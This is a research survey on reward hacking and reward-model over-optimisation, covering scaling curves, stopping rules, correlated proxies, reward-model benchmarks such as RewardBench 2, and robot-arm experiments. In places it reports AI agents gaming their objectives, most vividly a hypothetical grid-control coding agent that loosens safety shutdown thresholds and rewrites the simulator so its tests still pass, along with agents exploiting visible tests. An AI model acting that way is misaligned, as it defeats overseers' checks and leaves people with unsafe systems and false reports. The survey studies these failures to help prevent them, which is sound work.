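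A pass mark below perfect agreement therefore cannot certify a proxy for every possible path of training. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster, and it counts disagreements about behaviour that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. The measure W from the STARC paper does reflect the size of the loss. But a pass mark that a realistic proxy could meet has to apply only to a limited set of policies or a limited amount of optimisation.

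### Over-optimisation curves

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to vary the amount of optimisation. The agent draws n candidates from its starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If the parcel robot does this with Z, it picks C whenever C is among the candidates:

| Candidates (n) | Chance that C is among them | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.99 |
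| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The reward model and its average error are the same in every row, but Z goes from an excellent guide with ten candidates to a useless one with 10,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for language models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward followed

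- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level when the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. The formula also passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

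Larger reward models and more data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Later work confirmed the early part of the curve and filled in the role of data, which Gao and colleagues couldn't describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the gain is at most

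σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N independent draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses. So once K exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation has nothing left to work with.

In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The curve implies that more data adds very little room for optimisation, since ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL budget by only 2.3. It levels off where Gao's curves turn down, so it indicates when to stop optimising but not how much harm comes from continuing.

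Fresh feedback seems to help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times during optimisation should add βd log k to the final true reward, if α and β stay the same. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds of retraining.

The rise and fall also occurs with newer reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing between two texts. In a creative-writing experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), special training raised such a judge's accuracy on fixed data from 60% to 83%. The policy that learned from the trained judge reached a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the untrained judge stood at 542. The trained judge therefore gave a better result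 only if the policy's training stopped at the peak.

### When to stop

The simplest defence is to stop optimising before the true reward falls, but a designer who can't see the true reward doesn't know when that will happen. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from the geometry of the policies.

The parcel robot's policies again form a triangle, and the robot starts in the centre, where it chooses each action a third of the time. Suppose a proxy gives 0.9 for the customer, 1 for the neighbour and 0 for the road, and training always moves the robot in the direction that raises the proxy most steeply. At first the robot chooses the road less often and both other actions more often, and its true return rises from 0.53 to 0.79. Once it reaches the edge of the triangle, where it never chooses the road, the proxy rises only gently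 as the robot moves towards always choosing the neighbour, and the true return falls to 0.60.

The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the slopes of the proxy and the true reward, the angle that STARC distances track. If the robot is moving at an angle φ to the slope of the proxy, the true return can fall only if φ + θ is more than 90°. The robot therefore stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the proxy's full slope. In the example, θ is 29° and φ is 85° along the edge, so the robot stops at 0.79. If the designer had believed that θ was at most 5°, the robot would have continued to 0.60.

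The rule can also stop an agent too soon. From the same starting point, a robot that trains on proxy P reaches the edge between the customer and the road with a true return of 0.63. If it kept training, it would end up handing every parcel to the customer. The rule stops it at the edge because θ is 73° for P, and further training would lower the return under some other true reward at that angle.

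Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small grids, trees and random environments, with randomly generated rewards. The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the return by an average of between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

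### Correlation under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) says that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they expect. In a traffic simulator, the true reward is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers. But self-driving cars that maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

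Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 on the states and actions that a base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. Ruling out reward hacking in this sense is a much less strict requirement than ruling out any pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

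The definition leads to a guarantee. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

true gain / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The gains are relative to the base policy, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The χ² divergence is the average, over what the new policy does, of

(how often the new policy does it / how often the base policy does it) − 1

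For the robot with reward model Z, r is 0.95. Always choosing the customer has a χ² of 1, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.14 (the actual gain is 0.20). Always choosing the road has a χ² of 999, and the formula doesn't guarantee any gain.

Designers can also use the formula as a training objective, by subtracting σ_P√((1 − r²)χ²) from the expected proxy reward. The robot would then choose the customer about 98% of the time and the road 2%, for a true return of 0.98. With a KL penalty, even the best choice of λ gives only 0.88. χ² grows with the ratio of an action's new frequency to its old one, while KL grows with the logarithm of that ratio, so χ² penalises actions that used to be rare much more heavily.

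In tasks with many steps, it also matters what the penalty compares. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. Their results, as median true rewards (in thousands for traffic and glucose), were:

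| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

For the chatbot, which gives a single answer, comparing actions and comparing visits amount to the same thing.

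The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found using the true reward. A designer would have to estimate r instead, perhaps from human judgements of the base policy's behaviour. The guarantee also no longer holds once the agent does something the base policy never does, so it is least useful for agents meant to discover new solutions. In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty prevented hacking but achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

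### Do more capable agents need better rewards?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a proxy reward that is harmless for a weak agent can be disastrous for a very capable one. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. A weak agent that acts at random does little harm, but a highly capable one loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass.

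Their main theorem concerns how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward. To keep the true reward above a safety threshold V, on a scale where the best outcome is 1, the proxy needs at least

(1/p) × KL(V ‖ v) bits

Here v is roughly the value that an agent achieves by optimising a reward unrelated to the true one, and the KL divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried is p. When p is small, the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

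If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but feasible. The formula counts the bits needed to find any safe outcome, which are few unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive number by suggesting that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, but the formula doesn't require describing an outcome in full.

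The theorem also assumes that the reward for one outcome provides no information about the reward for any other, but real reward models are trained to generalise. The paper addresses this by grouping outcomes with equal rewards, and argues that p would be as small for a group as for a single outcome. This follows only under special assumptions, such as that an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can reach all of them. An agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact sequence of sensor readings but a very good chance of producing some sequence in which the lights stay on. If p is close to 1 for a group like that, the bound shrinks to a few bits.

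The agent in the theorem knows its environment and optimises a fixed proxy perfectly, whereas real developers stop training early and can retrain the reward model. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting optimisation can help. However few bits the designer supplies, some combination of proxy and optimisation level does better than an uninformed policy. They don't calculate how the tolerable error changes as an agent becomes more capable.

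Best-of-n sampling, where an agent picks the option with the highest proxy reward out of n candidates, gives a rough estimate of how one aspect of capability, the number of options an agent can search, affects the result. If a share q of candidates are bad but get the highest proxy reward, the chance of picking one is about nq while nq is small. Keeping that chance below 1% requires q to be below about 0.01/n, so an agent that searches a thousand times as many options needs a reward model that makes such errors at one-thousandth the rate.

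Other experiments found that larger or stronger models exploited the reward about as much as weaker ones, or less. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on visible tests, which they could optimise for, and on held-out tests. Agents based on stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but even the strongest had one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, but a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of two reward designs.

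These results are compatible with the calculation, because a larger model doesn't necessarily search more options. It may also understand better what its designers meant, so that more of the options it considers are good. The tolerable error shrinks as optimisation increases, and the effect of capability depends on whether the model uses it to understand the task or to search for high scores. None of these experiments came close to the perfect optimiser that Marklund and colleagues consider.

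### Stating the optimisation pressure

A usable score for a reward model must be reported with the amount of optimisation it covers. A KL divergence alone isn't enough to specify that amount. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a limit established with one method doesn't carry over to the other. A policy can also change a great deal in ways that don't affect the reward, or change its behaviour substantially through a small, well-targeted shift.

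The score should come with the starting policy, the optimisation method and the furthest point at which someone checked the true reward or a trusted substitute for it. For reward model Z, the entry might read: "average error 0.002 on data from this policy; true return 0.99 with best-of-10 sampling; untested beyond that." A reader considering best-of-1,000 would then know that the score doesn't cover it. The same applies to optimisation after training, such as when a user draws a hundred answers from the finished model and keeps the one the reward model rates highest.

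## Do scores for reward models predict the agents they train?

Developers of language models usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of test items. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. *RewardBench* (2024) established this format with prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety.

A test like this takes minutes and involves no training, so its value depends on how well it predicts the reward model's performance in use. People use reward models to pick the best of several answers from a finished language model, or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Accuracy predicts success at picking answers much better than success at training.

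### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder format. For most items, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are real messages to chatbots that had not appeared in earlier tests. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models, because a reward model might otherwise seem to predict a policy's test results only because both had been tested on the same questions.

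| Domain | Items | What is wrong with the bad answers | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "don't use the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | They reach the wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should refuse, or the reverse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They drift off the topic | 98.4 |
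| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right | 81.2 |

The labels come from different sources. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which answer was accurate, and this requirement removed about 30% of the items. Programs check whether answers follow the precise instructions, and people checked every maths item by hand.

The Ties domain also tests the size of the score differences. If a language model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow, red and green are both correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 0.9, green 0.6 and brown 0.5. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown. The reward model loses marks for this because training on these scores would do more to make the language model always answer "red" than to stop it answering "brown".

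The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties item counts almost five times as much as one Focus item. The top model in the paper's table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1. Newer models do not necessarily score higher. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public reward models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the best scored 72.7.

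Published scores are not always comparable, either. *R-Align* (2026) lists 87.9 for Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, but that score comes from a pairwise evaluation, where guessing gets 50%. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly could score anywhere from 70% to 90% when it has to rank the right answer above three wrong ones, depending on whether its mistakes fall on the same items.

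### Picking the best answer

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. A fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The average score of the picked answers correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The two tasks are very similar, since both require finding the best answer in a small set. Malik and colleagues chose a weak model because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that it mattered less which one was picked. The correlation may therefore be lower for the stronger models that people would most like to improve.

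Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weaker link in a more controlled setting. They trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured what share of the possible gain in true reward a policy achieved by optimising the proxy. With best-of-n sampling, the correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75.

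They also considered what accuracy would imply in an ideal case, where the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. If a is the accuracy, best-of-n sampling then achieves

sin(π(a − ½))

of the gain that it would achieve with the true reward, whatever n is. An accuracy of 60% gives 31% of the gain, 75% gives 71% and 90% gives 95%. If real errors were like this, accuracy would be all anyone needed to know. But Wen and colleagues found proxies with similar accuracy that behaved quite differently. With some, the true reward kept rising as n grew, and with others it rose and then fell, which independent normal noise cannot cause.

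A high correlation also doesn't mean that the reward models are worth using. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 reward models with best-of-32 sampling on five sets of questions with checkable answers. The models' ranking by pairwise accuracy closely matched their ranking by results, with a median Kendall's τ of 0.86. Yet in 30 of the 70 combinations of reward model and question set, the reward model did worse than always returning the same sample number, such as the seventh answer to every question. The paper picked the best such number in hindsight, so its advantage over random choice is luck and should be no more than about 5 percentage points.

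### Learning from the reward model's choices

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts what people think of the model trained with it. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a fixed set of answer pairs. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one in the pair, and another answer, drawn by rank, became the rejected one. The researchers then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and collected 12,190 votes.

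Frick and colleagues compared the results with many scores for the reward models. The best predictor was simple accuracy on 16,038 earlier human judgements, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt, instead of its average accuracy, raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest this is because a language model can exploit a weakness in any one domain. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models in the right overall order barely predicted the results, and the original RewardBench score was negatively correlated with them.

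With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also picked the best predictor from a large collection after seeing the results, which tends to inflate the correlation. The trained models' Arena scores ranged only from 1172 to 1216, a gap at which the best model would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained model's 1178, though within the margin of error. Reward model size didn't help much. The reward model with 340 billion parameters came last, and the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 clearly beat the 20-billion-parameter version.

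In DPO, the reward model scores only answers from the starting policy, not the new kinds of answer that training produces. The experiment is therefore more like best-of-n sampling than its name suggests. Frick and colleagues warn that other algorithms may require different things of a reward model.

### Reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm in which the reward model scores new answers throughout training. They used 17 reward models and started every run from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averages 54.1 on their nine tests.

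| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with similar training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu models but deliberately bad | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu models, with different training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

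Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced as good a policy as the one that scored 68.7. The highest-scoring reward model of all, at 72.9, raised the policy's average by 0.4 points, although it was the best at picking one answer out of 16.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is 0.72, but this depends entirely on three bad models. Among the other 14, the benchmark score has a correlation of −0.72 with the PPO result and 0.66 with the best-of-16 result. A benchmark can therefore identify very bad reward models and still tend to rank the rest in the wrong order for PPO.

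Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last two rows to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. The mismatch can be small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. They also found that reward models tend to score answers from their own family slightly higher than other reward models do, but they did not establish that this caused the poor results. They advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model instead of using the finished reward model. Each PPO score comes from the best checkpoint, so the scores would not show whether a policy improved and then collapsed.

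*R-Align* describes such a collapse. It trained copies of Qwen3-8B with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Qwen3-14B is from the same family as the policies, so the collapse with RRM-32B may be another case of mismatch.

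For Wen and colleagues' ten synthetic reward models, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.75 under best-of-n sampling to 0.64 under PPO. All ten had the same base model as the policy, so a mismatch between base models can't explain the drop. Low reward variance and large errors on answers that are rare before training could contribute.

Li and colleagues ran a newer comparison in which only the reward model varied. They trained four versions of Gemma3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, to write a critique of two answers and then choose between them. They then used each version as the reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-4B for 100 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

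| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark average produced the best policy on all three tests. The other three were so close, both on the benchmarks and in their policies' results, that their order means little, so the experiment effectively compares one better reward model with three similar ones. It does show that the reward model and policy needn't come from the same family, because Gemma and Qwen are unrelated. It also shows that a reward model can help with one skill while hurting another. With three of the four, the policy got better at open-ended conversation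 but slightly worse at following precise instructions, as measured by IFEval.

EnGRICH's reward model differs from the others mainly in how it learned to write critiques. A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so training on verdicts alone also rewards lucky guesses. Li and colleagues also rewarded critiques for covering the points a human critic would raise. When they removed this reward, the share of correct verdicts that rested on an unreliable critique rose from 17% to 26%. Nobody has yet tested whether that share predicts how well the trained policy performs better than accuracy does.

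### Which test items predict best?

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways to build a test from the same maths problems. They scored 14 public reward models on each and checked which test best predicted over-optimisation. To measure over-optimisation, they drew up to 1,024 answers per problem, fitted one curve to the proxy reward and one to the true reward as n grew, and calculated

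γ = area between the two curves / area under the true curve

A γ of 0 means the proxy rises exactly as the true reward does. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so a test that predicts it with less computation would be useful. The table gives r² for two policies, where r² is the share of the variation in γ that the test score accounts for.

| Right answer | Wrong answers | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
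|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from an untuned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an untuned GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
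| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row shows the original RewardBench maths test, whose scores predict nothing. Solutions written by people averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) and skipped steps, while machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could pass or fail an item on style alone. Scores predict far better when right and wrong answers look alike and the wrong ones come from many models. Malik and colleagues noticed a similar problem when building their factuality items: reward models spotted errors more easily when a language model had inserted them on request than when language models had made them on their own.

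Using several wrong answers helped only if they differed in more than style. Three restyled versions of one answer did worse than a single answer from a random model. In the last row, Kim and colleagues counted a reward model as correct only if it scored every right answer above every wrong one. When they instead averaged over the nine pairs, r² fell from 0.94 to 0.89 for the Mistral policy and from 0.84 to 0.71 for the Llama policy. As with TAC, an average hardly reflects the one wrong answer that an optimiser will find.

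γ is almost bound to track best-of-64 results on the same problems, because both come from picking the highest-scoring answers. Its correlation with PPO results, with an r² above 0.7, is better evidence that it predicts results. But the tests that best predicted γ were not the ones that best predicted PPO results. One test had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend γ as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as a target.

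Wen and colleagues also found that more answers per prompt helped, but much less than in Kim and colleagues' study. With five answers instead of two, the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.64 to 0.67. When they allowed for the effort of ranking the extra answers, the benefit for PPO disappeared. Their original items may have been better than the worst of Kim and colleagues' designs, leaving less room for improvement.

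Wen and colleagues got mixed results when they tested reward models on answers from the policy to be trained. For PPO, these answers gave a rank correlation of 0.65, against 0.61 for the original RewardBench answers and 0.53 to 0.60 for answers from three other models. For best-of-n sampling, they gave 0.64, the lowest of any source. The quality of the answers mattered more. Tests that compared top answers with middling ones predicted PPO results best, presumably because a policy under training soon stops producing bad answers and the reward model then has to distinguish good answers from better ones.

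Shang and colleagues use the starting policy to give less weight to ranking errors that would hardly affect policy gradient. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, their adjusted versions of accuracy usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Agents, steps and checkable answers

There are now benchmarks for reward models that judge language model agents on long tasks. *SeekJudge* (2026) presents a judge for agents that operate a computer, and it scores between 70 and 84 on three of these benchmarks. The judge uses the same threshold for every task to decide whether an attempt succeeded. But the paper points out that GRPO only compares attempts at the same task, so a judge that scores every attempt at one task too low by the same amount does no harm in training.

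The reverse problem, where a judge is accurate but useless in training, is more serious. Suppose an agent succeeds at half its tasks 90% of the time and at the other half 10% of the time. A judge can get 90% of its verdicts right by passing every attempt at the easy tasks and failing every attempt at the hard ones, whatever the agent did. Because it gives every attempt at a task the same score, it can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

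In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters had strong accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but during training it gave almost the same reward to all four answers in each group examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave rewards that differed more within each group, and it produced the best policy. The paper examined only eight groups per judge, but it concludes that developers should choose a judge by the policy it trains.

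Scoring the answers in a group together may also make training more stable. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. With reward models that score one answer at a time, GRPO training failed in two of four set-ups. One policy repeated exclamation marks whatever the question, and the other made things up more often, rising from 40% of cases before training to 52%. A reward model that compared several answers at once avoided both failures.

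Some reward models for long tasks judge each step. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained such a reward model alongside the policy and compared this with keeping the reward model fixed. In a text-based household game, training raised the reward model's accuracy on single steps from 47% to 52%, and the policy's success rate was 56%, compared with 51% when the reward model was fixed. In programming, where the reward model writes tests for the policy's code, the share of correct tests on one benchmark rose from 28% to 73%, but the policy solved 40.0% of the problems, compared with 38.8% when the reward model was fixed. On two other benchmarks, the tests improved almost as much, but the policy gained less than one percentage point. The policy was also rewarded for the verified final result, which may have already given it most of the information the better tests could provide.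 The reward model also reached its final accuracy only at the end of training, so the policy learned from a less accurate version for much of the time.

When a program can check the final answer, as in many maths problems, the reward model's accuracy hardly matters, but a high training reward still doesn't show that the policy has learned something useful. *CircuitLens* (2026) trained language models on different selections of maths problems with the same kind of reward. Training reward had a correlation of −0.18 with later test results. The selection with the lowest training reward, 0.27, led to the best results on two tests. It contained problems the model mostly failed, so the model received little reward while practising what it couldn't yet do.

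### The wrong drawer

An outcome measure that is independent of the reward can still miss a problem if it is too coarse. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded from eight images of it. The simulator separately recorded which drawer the robot opened.

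Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points, with margins of error of about 3 to 5 points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |
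| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A developer would normally check that the reward model can tell successes from failures and that the success rate goes up. Robometer passed both checks. The first check used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. But this is an average over two kinds of failure. In most failed attempts the robot got nowhere, and Robometer recognised these easily, with an AUROC of about 0.91. Between successes and wrong-drawer attempts, it was only 0.54. Since wrong-drawer attempts made up 17% of the failures, the average came out as

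0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The effect on training follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. When the penalty's weight λ is large, the share of attempts with a given outcome changes by a factor of roughly

1 + (average reward for that outcome − average reward overall)/λ

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average for the robot's current attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer attempts both scored far above the overall average, so both became more common, while attempts that made no progress became rarer. This would have happened even if Robometer had always scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer attempts.

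Before training the robot on a second task, Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict the results. The robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. It chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the red cube, and the rule had to be applied to the scores for those two outcomes. The rule predicted trouble in one of three arrangements of the cubes. During training, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

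A developer can use the same comparison to test any reward model by running the untrained policy, labeling what happened in each attempt, and checking whether a harmful outcome scores above the outcomes it could replace. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It was correct in all nine of the paper's studies, although Luo and colleagues made two of the predictions after training. Each study used one of two simple tasks.

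Training more gently only slowed the problem down. Re-rendering the images did work. In the new images, every object that the instruction didn't mention was back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. On a real robot arm, policies trained on the ordinary Robometer reward opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 attempts, compared with 11% for those trained on the corrected images and 8% for the untrained policy.

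Answers from the policy's own attempts were essential in Luo and colleagues' experiments but made little difference in Wen and colleagues'. Wen and colleagues combined them into a single accuracy score, while Luo and colleagues separated them by what went wrong. Separating them this way requires someone to anticipate each failure. The likely mistakes with drawers are easy to list, and a simulator can record them, but nobody has such a list for everything a chatbot might say.

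## Is such a measure needed before general intelligence?

The measures described so far catch some faults in a reward function and miss others. How much that matters depends on what the reward is for. Some researchers expect reinforcement learning to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can flexibly achieve many kinds of goals in many settings. Their work, combined with that of their critics, suggests an argument that measurement has to come first:

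1. General intelligence may come from agents that learn to maximise reward.
2. A capable agent with the wrong reward can do serious harm.
3. At some level of capability, finding the error by trial and error is too dangerous or comes too late.
4. Developers therefore need to measure the quality of a reward function before they train such an agent on it.

Each of the first three steps has prominent defenders. The fourth is usually only implied.

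### Who holds each step

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the best-known statement of the first step, argues that maximising a simple reward can require many abilities if the world is complicated enough. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful learning agent in a rich environment would develop general intelligence in the same way, but they do not guarantee how much experience it would need.

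Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that rewards should be based on the consequences of an agent's actions, such as a student's exam results or a user's resting heart rate. A person who judges an agent's plan in advance, they argue, will not reward a strategy whose value that person does not see.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is relevant to the second step because it proposes training agents on learned reward models and openly discusses the risk. Leike and colleagues write that the approach "relies heavily on the quality of the reward model". They reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues don't assume that more capable agents are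 always worse here, since such agents may also be better at avoiding unsafe states.

Byrnes (2025) states the third step most clearly, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton. Leike and colleagues support part of it, pointing out that some outcomes, such as a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients, are so harmful that an agent must learn to avoid them without ever experiencing them. Feedback on what the agent has already done can't teach this, so the reward model has to be right about events that haven't happened.

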